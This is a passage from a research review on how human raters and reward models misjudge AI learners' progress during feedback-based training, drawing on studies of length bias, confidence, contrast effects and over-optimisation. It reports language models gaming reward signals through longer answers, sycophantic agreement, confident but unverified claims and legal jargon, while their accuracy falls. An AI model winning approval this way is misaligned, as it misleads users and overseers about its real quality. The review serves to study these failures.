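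In a follow-up, the model rewrote the weaker documents to be longer than the better ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. They had chosen the better document 70.3 percent of the time, and now they chose it 43.7 percent of the time. If quality adds Q points to an even 50 percent, and length adds L points to whichever document is longer, then

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

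which gives Q = 7.0 and L = 13.3. On this simple model, about two-thirds of the better document's original advantage went with its length.

The lawyers may have had good reasons for some of the reversals. A longer document can contain more useful analysis, and a document was called "better" only because the researchers had asked for higher quality. How much the documents differed in length also made little difference in the original pairs. The lawyers chose the better document 64.0 percent of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference in length and 65.7 percent in the quarter with the largest.

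Ordinary users show a similar pattern. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers from 21 language models, which 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 in late 2023. Of the 12 features they measured, length had the strongest association with the ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others to the same question got 5.6 more points, while one that was one standard deviation more relevant got 3.7 more. People also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, but the density of numbers and names in an answer had almost no relation to how factual it seemed.

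The data contain no measure of correctness, so some of the longer answers may have deserved their ratings. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight, which fits a real preference for brevity. In another set of human preference data, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest difference in length between chosen and rejected answers. Length probably matters most when the rater has little other information to judge by.

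Training can amplify even a modest preference. Wen and colleagues describe work by Singhal and colleagues (2023), who trained a language model using a reward model built from votes on a question-and-answer site. The language model's answers became longer and worse.

Developers now try to remove this bias from reward models, but they sometimes overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several of these models. An older model did no better than chance at telling correct answers from wrong ones when both were of ordinary length, but it usually preferred the correct answers when they were wordy. Some newer models, trained on data chosen to avoid a preference for length, favoured short wrong answers over correct ones. If a learner were trained on one of these newer models, brevity rather than length would be the misleading cue.

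### Confident wording

Confident wording can satisfy an evaluator even when evidence is missing. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a language model before and after RLHF. The evaluator gave more than 80 percent of the trained model's answers the top rating for satisfaction, an increase of 48 percent. In a marketplace test, the trained model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and true but misleading statements. The satisfaction ratings are evidence about human teachers only to the extent that the evaluator judged as people do.

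According to Chen and colleagues' summary, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. In one example from the reading task, a rater accepted a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but the language model had made up the statistics.

People don't always rate a model lower for being cautious. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, phrases that expressed caution or caveats had almost no association with ratings (0.05 points), although refusals and reminders that the speaker was only an AI lowered them by about 2 points. Counting phrases is a crude way to measure confidence, and a warning about safety is different from an admission of doubt. Still, the result suggests that people don't dislike careful answers in general.

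The increase in vague qualifiers may also make a learner look better than it is, because a vague claim is harder to prove wrong than a bold one. A learner could gain approval by claiming less, and teachers who watch only for overconfidence would miss this.

### Agreement with the user

The evidence on flattery is mixed. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested how often people and language models preferred an answer that had been altered to agree more with the user. Language models preferred the altered answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people preferred it about 50 percent of the time, the rate expected if flattery made no difference to them.

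Sharma and colleagues, whose earlier study started much of this research, used existing human preference data and came to a different conclusion. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* reports that they found people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. The two results may not conflict, because someone rating an answer to another person's question has no belief of their own to defend, while the person who asked might.

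A small average preference for agreement among raters can be enough to make a model more agreeable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls the earlier evidence mostly observational and formally explains how raters' biased choices lead to a biased reward and then to a more agreeable model. In the simplest case, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers earn a higher learned reward on average than other answers. Raters don't have to prefer agreement in every pair, or even notice it.

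How harmful the agreement is depends on how often users are right. If their stated beliefs are correct 70 percent of the time, a model that always agrees with them will also be correct 70 percent of the time. A developer who tests the model mostly on such questions will see high approval and decent accuracy, even though the model confirms users' mistakes in the other 30 percent of cases, where they most needed a correction.

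Training on users' reactions may be riskier than training on paid raters' judgments. Chandna and colleagues stress this distinction and say that training on user feedback has already caused misleading behaviour in real products. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it was too agreeable.

### When approval and accuracy rise together

Approval follows accuracy when getting the answer right is the easiest way to earn approval. This requires that the learner has the information to find the right answer and that the teacher can recognise it. The repeat of the reading task met the first condition by giving the learner the whole passage, which the reward model also received. In the mathematical model that Lang and colleagues build on, a rater who sees everything meets the second condition. With unlimited comparisons, that rater's choices determine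 every attempt's return up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

A misleading cue, such as length, does no harm as long as it correlates with quality. In the original pairs from Yang and colleagues, the better document was nearly always longer. The ranking from the lawyers' combined choices had an average correlation of 0.91 per task with the three quality levels, although individual choices were right only about two-thirds of the time. That ranking would look like excellent judgement, but a learner rewarded for those choices could add length more easily than quality, and length would then no longer indicate quality.

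A model's accuracy can also rise with little or no rise in people's approval of its answers. Wen and colleagues also trained their models with a reward only for answers that were actually correct, and had people judge the results on 160 of the questions. Accuracy rose, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. The reading model had learned to pick the right answer without learning to argue for it, so raters often marked themselves as unsure. Teachers who judged that model by its arguments would have missed its gain in accuracy. On the programming task, raters' confidence matched the correctness of the answers better than before.

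A researcher can test whether appearance is raising a rating by changing the appearance while keeping the skill the same, for example by filming the robot's grasp from a second angle or rewriting an answer at twice the length with no new facts. If the rating changes, the teacher was partly rating the appearance. To test whether training made this problem worse, the researcher can collect questions that the learner got wrong both before and after training, and compare how often teachers approved the wrong answers each time. If teachers approved them more often after training, the wrong answers have become more convincing, regardless of any change in accuracy.

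## What misjudged progress does to training

When a teacher's misjudgement of progress affects their feedback, the damage to training depends largely on whether such errors are random or lean in one direction. Training combines many judgements, so only the random errors cancel out, as they do when ratings are averaged.

### Random errors and shared errors

Developers usually train reward models on pairwise preferences with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It turns a difference in reward into the chance that a person picks one answer over another. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write it in a form equivalent to

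P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)/β))

Here a and b are the rewards of the two answers, and β sets how noisy the choices are. With β = 1, people choose an answer that is better by 1 about 73 percent of the time, and one that is better by 3 about 95 percent of the time. Training inverts the formula, so if a share p of people chose A, the learned difference in reward is ln(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose A really is better by 1, but tired teachers press the wrong button for one pair in five. The share of labels that favour A is then 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 0.639, and the learned difference is ln(0.639/0.361) = 0.57. The reward model still scores A higher, but by less than the true difference.

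Now suppose that nobody presses the wrong button, but A looks odd and every teacher marks it down by 1.5. A's apparent advantage over B falls from 1 to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so only 38 percent of the labels favour A and the reward model learns that B is better. Collecting more labels makes the model more likely to learn this wrong ranking.

| Chance that most labels favour A | 11 labels | 101 labels |
|---|---|---|
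| One label in five flipped at random | 83% | 99.8% |
| Every teacher marks A down by 1.5 | 20% | 0.6% |

Even if the errors are random, a developer at this rate still needs about three times as many comparisons to be equally sure which answer is better. Flipped labels also shrink large differences more than small ones (a true difference of 3 becomes 1.2), so a learner weighing a safe small gain against a risky large one may choose wrongly.

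An error does less harm when only some teachers share it. If the others judge A fairly, A stays ahead until about 65 percent of the labels come from teachers who dislike how it looks.

An error that affects every answer equally does no harm to comparisons, because the differences between answers stay the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that adds a constant to every true reward still ranks answers correctly, even though its numbers are wrong. Similarly, a teacher who underrates every behaviour by the same amount can still supply perfect comparisons.

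### Praise that depends on the learner's history

When teachers give evaluative feedback, they see one action rather than two options to compare, so they have to judge it against something else, often what the learner did before.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The workers first learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. For two rounds, the bad dogs walked straight across the green squares, the alright dogs took a detour around them, and the good dogs took the shortest clean route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. After each step, the worker set a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (reward).

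The first step of that last round received an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The step was the same in all three cases, but it was an improvement for a dog that had been bad.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback measures advantage, which is how much better a move is than the learner's usual behaviour:

advantage = Q − V

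A move's advantage is Q − V, where Q is the return the learner can expect if it makes that move and then follows its current policy, and V is the return it can expect if it follows its policy from the start. Suppose three moves lead to returns of 0, 1 and 2. If the learner nearly always makes the worst move, V is about 0 and the middle move has an advantage of about +1. Once the learner nearly always makes the best move, V is about 2 and the middle move's advantage is about −1. The best move's advantage shrinks towards zero as the learner adopts it, which would explain why some teachers praise less as training goes on, although they may also be getting tired.

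The dog experiment fits this idea only partly. If a dog always takes detours, another detour has an advantage of zero, yet teachers punished that dog at least as much as a good dog that had got worse. They probably judged the dog against the goal as well as against its past. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with any method that assumes a given move always earns the same feedback.

### What happens when the teacher misjudges the policy

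If feedback measures advantage, it depends on how good the teacher thinks the learner already is. For example, a robot may have learned to make the best of three moves while its teacher thinks it still makes the worst. When the robot tries the middling move, the teacher sees progress and sends +1, although −1 would be correct. A teacher who overrates a beginner makes the opposite mistake and gives negative feedback for a real improvement.

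Whether this does lasting damage depends on the learning method. Many reinforcement learning methods compute a temporal-difference (TD) error after each move:

TD error = reward + γ × value of the new situation − value of the old situation

On average this equals the advantage, so MacGlashan and colleagues built a method called COACH that replaces it with the teacher's signal. They used COACH to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot.

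Their mathematics implies that COACH can tolerate a teacher who misjudges only V. Such a teacher adds the same error to the signal for every move in a given situation, and these errors cancel out on average, provided the robot keeps trying all the moves and the teacher responds to each. Errors about Q, like those of the teacher who expects a fumble after the risky move in Dandekar and colleagues' example, do not cancel out in this way.

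The TAMER method is more fragile. It learns to predict the teacher's signal for each move and picks the move with the highest prediction, so it treats old and new praise as labels for the same fixed quantity. If the teacher stops praising a move because the robot has mastered it, the prediction for that move falls and the robot may abandon it. MacGlashan and colleagues report that this unlearning can happen in practice.

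### Preferences as regret

Researchers usually assume that people choosing between two clips compare the total reward in each, known as the partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) instead proposes that they compare regret, which is how far the moves in a clip fall short of the best ones available.

In one clip, the corridor robot walks from square 1 to square 3, towards the exit. In the other, it walks back from 3 to 1. Neither clip contains a reward, so the partial-return model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. Under the regret model, each move in the first clip is the best available and has a regret of zero, while each of the two moves in the second has a regret of about 0.09. The regret model therefore predicts that people will prefer the first clip, as most surely would.

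Regret is also an advantage with the sign reversed, but it compares each move with perfect play instead of the learner's current policy. A teacher who judges by regret therefore judges a clip the same way early and late in training. The dog trainers' feedback did not stay constant in this way, although it was on single steps rather than a choice between clips.

The paper proves that its regret method finds the best policies when given unlimited preferences from people who choose by regret. The partial-return method has no such guarantee, even when people choose by partial return. The regret method also did better with preferences collected from real people.

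*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people choose by regret but the learning method assumes partial return. The method then learns the optimal advantage of each move and uses it as a reward. If it learns the advantage without error, the robot still does well, because the best move scores 0 and every other move scores less.

But comparing clips of the same length can't determine where the reward's zero point is. Adding 0.1 to the reward for every move raises both clips' totals equally and leaves every preference unchanged. The corridor robot would then earn 0.1 for stepping out through the exit, which ends the episode. Stepping back and forth in front of the exit would earn it about 0.1 every two steps for as long as the episode lasts, so it would learn to stay inside.

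### Rewarding a dog for walking in circles

People create the same trap when they give praise directly. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 online workers to train dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping into the garden beside it. Each worker judged 24 single steps by different dogs, on a scale from −1 for a mild shock to +1 for treats. When the researchers added up the feedback for a six-step loop along the path and back through the garden to the start, the total averaged +1.20, a net reward.

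A dog that maximizes reward should therefore walk the loop before going home, or never go home at all. Of the 39 teachers, 36 rewarded at least one such loop. Many of them praised any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could gain reward by pacing back and forth.

Most teachers didn't correct this when they trained a single dog that improved over several days. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the loop still earned +0.67 after two perfect days. After seven, it earned +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero, but teachers were still praising correct steps along the path.

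The teachers broadly knew how the dog was doing, so misjudging it was not what led them to give feedback that would have misled it. A small gap between rating and score therefore does not guarantee useful feedback. Teachers rated the dog's ability after each day, and these ratings had an average correlation of about 0.95 with its true ability. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because raising the rating by the same amount every day would have produced a correlation of about 0.92.

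In a further experiment, actual learning algorithms controlled the dogs. Each of 180 people trained one dog for ten short rounds. Some dogs treated feedback as reward to collect, and others treated it as a hint about which behaviour the teacher had in mind. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the dogs that treated feedback as a hint reliably learned to enter the house. The others lingered on the path, where they received praise, and their teachers did not respond by reducing the praise for path steps.

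In simulations, every algorithm learned the task from an artificial teacher that rewarded entering the house and punished mistakes, but didn't praise each step. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise to communicate what is correct and do not design it as an incentive. A teacher who sees a dog pacing outside the door will probably think it hasn't understood the task, even though it has learned exactly what the feedback rewards.

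### Benefit of the doubt for weak robots

Expectations could also change when people intervene. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* tested this with 60 people who supervised a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. They could push the arm onto a better path at any time and believed it was learning from them, but it was following a script. Without corrections, it would have succeeded in 25 percent of its 64 attempts for half of the people and in 75 percent for the rest.

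The researchers expected people to trust the strong robot too much and the weak one too little. They report the reverse.

| | Weak robot (25% success) | Strong robot (75% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Coming failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Coming successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

When the robot's movements were easy to follow, people also stepped in earlier with a good robot than with a poor one. The researchers suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail.

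If this is right, low expectations do the most harm where the robot most needs help. Many methods treat silence as approval, so a missed correction teaches the robot that a failure was acceptable. An unnecessary correction is less harmful because it still shows the robot the right hole.

However, these figures conflict with the paper's report that failures made up 4.1 percent of the uncorrected attempts for the weak robot and 7.1 percent for the strong one. The weak robot would have failed 48 times and succeeded 16 times without correction, so the rates in the table imply that failures made up about 26 percent of its uncorrected attempts, compared with 1 percent for the strong robot. Swapping the two groups' success rates changes these results to about 4 and 9 percent, close to the reported figures. If the analysis mixed up the groups, the original prediction may have been right. Anyone planning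 to design a robot around the reversal should first check it against the raw data.

### The last learner the teacher saw

There is firmer evidence that people judge a learner against a recent example. Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, ran six experiments in which a total of 900 online workers rated videos of AI agents playing Atari games, from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"). Some watched a beginner before rating a middling agent, others watched an expert first, and a control group saw no other agent first.

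In all three games, people who had just seen a beginner rated the middling agent higher than the control group did, and people who had just seen an expert rated it lower. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. Practice with the rating scale can't explain it, because the ratings moved in opposite directions. Showing the game score weakened the effect of the expert but not that of the beginner. The researchers dropped people who failed a comprehension check, which left 31 to 41 per group in the main comparisons.

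A learner's performance varies during training, so the teacher sees good and bad attempts in contrast with each other. A teacher who has just watched an unusually good attempt may punish the next ordinary one, even if it is better than anything the learner managed last week.

Ramesh and colleagues simulated the consequences with an artificial trainer that multiplied every game reward by a factor that fell as the agent's best score rose. They report losses of up to 98 percent, but the results vary a great deal. These are the average scores near the end of training:

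| Game | Full reward | Linear cut, made once halfway | Linear cut at each new high score | Exponential cut at each new high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15.4 | 16.0 | −20.3 | −6.8 |
| Breakout | 24.2 | 40.9 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Space Invaders | 83.1 | 99.8 | 3.4 | 43.8 |
| Beam Rider | 489.4 | 988.5 | 527.5 | 239.7 |

A trainer that grew stricter once, by a linear rule, did no harm in any game, and in Beam Rider the agent scored twice as much. Frequent changes usually did serious damage. The simulation is a loose model of contrast, because it shrinks the reward for everything the agent does. Multiplying all rewards by the same number doesn't change which policy is best, so some of the loss may come from rewards that became too weak to learn from. The videos show that people's ratings shift, but the simulation gives little idea of how much a real teacher's shifting ratings would harm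 training.

### How much feedback a learner gets

A teacher's opinion of the agent might also affect how often they give feedback. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, tested this with people who trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. Some of the researchers thought teachers would stop giving feedback once an agent looked competent, while people who believed they were only critiquing a recording would continue. The two groups gave about the same amount of feedback, and their agents played about equally well.

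In a second experiment, with 79 people, some agents were programmed to play worse whenever their trainer's feedback dropped off. This was meant to attract the trainer's attention and so improve learning. Across all trainers, feedback did not become significantly more frequent, and the misbehaving agents learned significantly less than those that always played their best. Among trainers whose agents had learned to play reasonably well, misbehaviour did seem to bring more feedback, but the comparison included only 10 people in one group and 16 in the other, and the difference did not reach the usual standard of significance.

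Knox and colleagues offer two explanations for why the agents that looked worse than they were learned poorly. Feedback on bad moves may not help an agent tell good moves from the best ones, or frustrated trainers may have given worse feedback.

Some differences in feedback do not come from misjudging the learner. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 36 people score the same failures by a robot playing Set, a card game in which players look for three cards that match by certain rules. Nine people gave partial credit only for picking cards from the right answer, seven only for partly satisfying the rules, and 20 for both. All three approaches are sensible, but when the researchers trained models on scores that followed each person's pattern, some models learned the game significantly better than others.

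### When the reward model keeps approving

A reward model keeps its teachers' judgements fixed while a learner searches for whatever scores highest under them. A small example, adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), shows why this is risky. A language model answers a question with a good answer (true quality 0.9) 49 percent of the time, a fair one (0.6) 49 percent of the time, and a bad one (0.4) 2 percent of the time. The reward model gives each answer 0.6 times its quality, plus 0.4 if it contains a feature that impresses people. If only the bad answer has this feature, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64 respectively, so the bad answer scores highest.

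Before training, the model rarely produces the bad answer, so this reward model correctly ranks 92 percent of the pairs of different answers that the model produces. Training then multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales, so a smaller λ means stronger training.

| | Share of bad answers | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
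| λ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| λ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild training helps, mostly by replacing fair answers with good ones. As training gets stronger, the AI system shifts towards the one answer that the reward model badly overrates, and true quality falls while the average reward keeps rising. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues established the pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained other reward models on its preferences, and optimised language models against these imitations. The gold reward rose at first and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the fitted curve as

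gain in true reward = d × (u − w × ln d)

Here u and w are constants, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model's answers have moved from those it gave before training. The gain peaks where ln d = u/w − 1 and returns to zero where ln d = u/w, so the peak comes at 1/e, or 37 percent, of the distance at which the gain is gone, whatever the constants are. In the 2024 paper, the same curve fit methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of true reward.

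Mistakes about the best-looking answers matter most, because training pushes the learner towards those answers. In the theoretical analysis of *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a reward model that ranked only the top 10 percent of answers correctly still guided training well, while one that reversed the order at the top led to collapse.

More feedback helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons and found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases the achievable gain by only about 35 percent. They also advise letting the language model move further from its starting point only as the logarithm of the amount of data grows. The labels in these experiments were either correct or randomly noisy. If the teachers also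 shared a bias, the reward model would learn that bias in addition to making its own errors.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a legal-reasoning model through training and tested three early checkpoints on 84 questions. Between the first and the third, the training reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy fell from 50 to 33 percent. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon, so a reader who judged by style would have thought the model had improved.

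*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that true quality can also rise throughout training, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The pattern depends on whether the reward model's errors favour the behaviour that training makes more common. A developer can't tell from the reward curve alone which case applies. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that the curve can "certify progress while actual quality is declining".

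An obvious response is to collect new human judgements on the learner's latest answers and retrain the reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. New labels can correct a reward model that predicts its teachers' judgements poorly, but if the teachers themselves mark good answers down by 1.5 for looking odd, the new labels will contain the same error.

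## Showing teachers what the learner has learned

Teachers might make fewer such errors if they could see more of what the learner has learned. Researchers have tried showing them the learner's score, its uncertainty, its planned next move, the situations it can handle and the size of its prediction errors. A display can make the teacher's rating more accurate, raise the learner's score, or do both. For example, a teacher who finds out that a robot will never master a task judges the robot more accurately, but its performance doesn't improve.

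### Scores and uncertainty bars

The most direct approach is to show teachers the learner's score. *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) compared this with showing the learner's uncertainty. People trained a Tetris agent over the internet for up to a week. The agent used TAMER, so it learned only from the trainer's button presses for good and bad moves. Some trainers saw just the game. Others also saw either a bar for each game showing how many lines the agent had cleared, or a bar for each piece showing how uncertain the agent was about where to put it.

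The agent counted as uncertain when the board looked unlike the boards on which it had already received feedback. It described each board by 46 numbers, such as the column heights, and found the three most similar boards with feedback. Its uncertainty was a weighted sum of their distances from the current board, nearest first:

U = 0.55 d₁ + 0.30 d₂ + 0.15 d₃

If the distances are 2, 4 and 10, they give 1.1 + 1.2 + 1.5 = 3.8. When the trainer presses either button, the current board joins the list at a distance of 0. The three nearest distances become 0, 2 and 4, and U drops to 1.2. Praise and punishment shrink the bar equally, even if the trainer pressed the wrong button. The bar therefore measures how much feedback the agent has had on this kind of board and is a poor guide to how well it plays there.

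| | No display | Lines cleared | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| Training time, relative to no display | 1 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Pieces placed in training, relative to no display | 1 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Button presses, relative to no display | 1 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Lines per game after training | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

Both displays kept people training for longer. Li and colleagues conclude that showing the lines cleared improved the agent and that showing its uncertainty made it worse. The average scores differed in those directions, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.27 and p = 0.24).

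There is better evidence that the displays changed how people taught. On the table's averages, trainers who saw uncertainty bars pressed a button about 1.4 times as often per piece as trainers with no display, while those who saw the lines cleared pressed about a third as often. The uncertainty group also spread its feedback over a wider range of boards. Within that group, trainers whose feedback was more focused had better agents.

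Li and colleagues suspect that the uncertainty bar distracted people and that they pressed buttons to shrink it even when they had no opinion about the move. To test this, they took the recorded feedback of trainers who saw no display and added random praise or punishment to some of the boards that had received none. When they did this for a quarter of those boards, the average uncertainty and the final score came close to the uncertainty group's. After the first 400 pieces, though, adding feedback to half of those boards matched the group's uncertainty levels better. Careless presses could therefore have produced the result, but the simulation can't establish that anyone pressed carelessly.

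Among trainers who saw uncertainty bars, those who scored higher on empathy in a personality questionnaire trained worse agents (r = −0.73). Perhaps they were quicker to reassure an agent that seemed unsure. But the correlation is one of 24 that the researchers calculated, and only 38 people returned the questionnaire.

The study didn't measure whether either display made trainers' opinions more accurate. People tend to work towards whatever number they can see, which helps if the number measures what they want. In the boat race, where the agent earned points by circling for targets, showing the teacher the score would have encouraged them to reward the circling.

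### The learner's next move

Lines cleared and uncertainty give a teacher little information about what the learner would do. To show what it would do, Huang and colleagues' sorting agent moved towards the bin where it predicted an object would go when the teacher picked that object up. It moved faster when it was more confident.

The agent assigns a probability to each of many possible sorting rules, which weigh features such as distance and shape differently. It raises the probabilities of the rules that fit the teacher's examples. To predict the next placement, it averages over all the rules to get a probability for each bin. If the three bins have probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 percent, the agent moves towards the most likely bin at 40 percent of its top speed.

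The effect of seeing these predictions depended on what was wrong with the agent. The researchers built three versions of the agent and compared teaching with and without the display.

| Agent's starting point | Teacher's misjudgement with the display | Agent's score with the display |
|---|---|---|
| No preference between rules | Smaller for both sorting rules | No significant change |
| Strong preference for the nearest bin | No significant reduction reported | Higher |
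| Unable to take shape into account | Smaller for the rule about shape | Lower |

Outer objects belonged in the bin of the same shape, and teachers of the agent that preferred the nearest bin could see it making the same mistake with every one. They gave it more examples of outer objects, and it learned. Teachers of the agent that ignored shape also gave more of these examples, but it couldn't learn from them. The extra examples probably did harm, because when shape is ignored they look like evidence against the nearest-bin rule, which the agent could have learned.

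These teachers ended up with a worse agent but judged it more accurately. That may be the more useful outcome for someone who has to decide whether to keep training an agent or start again with a different one.

Teachers who know the algorithm well still need such a display. Huang and colleagues also simulated teachers who knew exactly how the agent updated its beliefs but not which beliefs it started with. These teachers significantly overestimated the agent without the display, but tracked its performance closely in most cases when they had it.

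The display can mislead if it leaves out confidence. Some of the online teachers saw the agent move at the same speed every time, and they tended to overestimate how well it knew the rule about shape. The researchers suggest that people took the constant speed for constant confidence. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 40 percent to the correct bin and 30 percent to each of the other two. It moves towards the correct bin every time, so a teacher might well rate its knowledge at 100 percent, but the study would score it at 40 percent, the probability it assigned to the correct bin.

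Whether that teacher is wrong depends on how the agent will act later. If it always chooses the most likely bin, it will sort all these objects correctly and the rating is right. If it chooses bins in proportion to their probabilities, it will sort only four in ten correctly. Anyone who uses this kind of display should decide which of these two behaviors the score should measure.

The physical robot turned its head towards the bin, and this display helped only the nine students who understood the gaze. They judged the robot's knowledge of the nearest-bin rule more accurately, gave more examples of outer objects and trained a better robot. The eight who misread the gaze showed none of these changes. Both groups had practised in the earlier round without the gaze, so practice is unlikely to explain the difference, but students who work out what a gaze means may also be better teachers in general.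 The speed of the head turn was meant to show the robot's confidence, but hardly anyone noticed that it varied, so the display effectively didn't convey confidence even to the nine.

The path of an arm can also show where it is heading. In the shape-fitting experiment, easily readable movements affected when people stepped in. A simple explanation before teaching starts would probably prevent many misreadings of paths and gazes.

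### Maps and test runs

A predicted move covers one situation at a time, but in their maze task, Sena and Howard showed teachers a map of what the robot would do from all 140 starting points. After each demonstration, a computer worked out the robot's path from each point and drew it in green if the robot would reach the goal without hitting anything, and in red if not. Each of the 30 teachers taught the robot without the map, with it, and with both the map and a set of rules about where to demonstrate next.

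The researchers measured teaching efficiency:

efficiency = share of starting points that succeed / number of demonstrations

Median efficiency was 7.6 percent without the map, 13.4 percent with it and 14 percent with the map and the rules. For example, 12 demonstrations that cover 91 percent of the starting points give an efficiency of 7.6 percent, and 7 that cover 94 percent give 13.4 percent. The paper says the map improved efficiency by about 180 percent, but 13.4 is 1.76 times 7.6, an increase of 76 percent. The rules made no significant difference to efficiency, perhaps because anyone looking at the map would go to the red patches anyway.

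A map like this needs a task that fits on a flat picture and a simulation that matches the real robot. If the simulation ignores a slipping gripper, for example, the map will be green in places where the robot drops things.

Lifting plants out of a tray was too complicated to show on a map, so teachers watched the robot arm make real attempts. Nine people saw no attempts until the end of each session, nine saw a replay of each demonstration, and nine chose which plants the robot should try. For the remaining nine, the robot tried the four corners and the centre of the tray after every demonstration.

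| What the teacher saw while teaching | Average efficiency in the third session |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.4% |
| A replay of the last demonstration | 11.9% |
| Attempts that the teacher chose | 13.7% |
| Five fixed test positions | 27.0% |

Teachers who chose the tests themselves did little better than those who saw nothing. Choosing an informative test is apparently hard, even for professional plant sorters. A designer who lets teachers test the learner should therefore also supply the test positions. The benefit of the fixed positions took time to appear, and in the first session they were not significantly better than replays or self-chosen tests.

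However, efficiency favours teachers who stop early, even if the learner scores lower. A single demonstration that covers 30 percent of the tray has an efficiency of 30 percent, while seven demonstrations that cover all of it have an efficiency of 14 percent. Watching the five test attempts also limited teachers to seven rounds per session, which alone could have raised their efficiency. These teachers left the most positions uncovered, so the fixed tests seem to have made each demonstration more useful without producing a more capable robot.

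People changed how they taught, which suggests that they used the maps and tests. But without ratings from the teachers, nobody knows how much either one narrowed the gap between perceived and measured learning.

### Prediction errors

Test runs show only what already affects behaviour. When knowledge of a distant goal spreads back slowly to earlier moves, a learner's estimates change long before its behaviour does. Several researchers have therefore tried to display the temporal-difference (TD) error, the learner's prediction error after each move.

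In *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher* (2020), 23 people used a joystick to teach a robot to point at balls in the right order. In one session, the robot only pointed. In the other, its face reacted positively, negatively or neutrally depending on the TD error, and it waved its hand before pointing when it was uncertain. Because the robot used both signals in the same session, a difference between the sessions can't be attributed to showing the TD error alone.

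A group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam tested a visual display of the same quantity. In *Guide Me Through the Unexpected* (2025), 12 people gave a robot demonstrations, with or without a display of where the results had deviated from its expectations. Without the display, people gave demonstrations where the robot failed, and with it, they chose places where the deviation was high. The evidence about learning comes from the group's later simulation of both strategies, in which varied, widespread demonstrations had a significant effect.

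A large deviation is not the same as a failure. If a robot drops a cup every time and has learned to predict this, its deviation is close to zero. A teacher who relied only on the display would leave this fault uncorrected.

Hilpert and colleagues designed a signal called Insight for teachers who think that a failing or exploring robot isn't learning. It is the average size of the last N TD errors, ignoring their signs:

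Insight = (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_N|) / N

Each δ is one TD error, calculated from the robot's estimates for its moves.

Suppose the cleaning robot has settled on a route and takes its last five steps to the exit. With invented estimates and a γ of 0.95, the first error is 0 + 0.95 × 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.09.

| Step | Reward | Estimate for this move | Estimate for the next move | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
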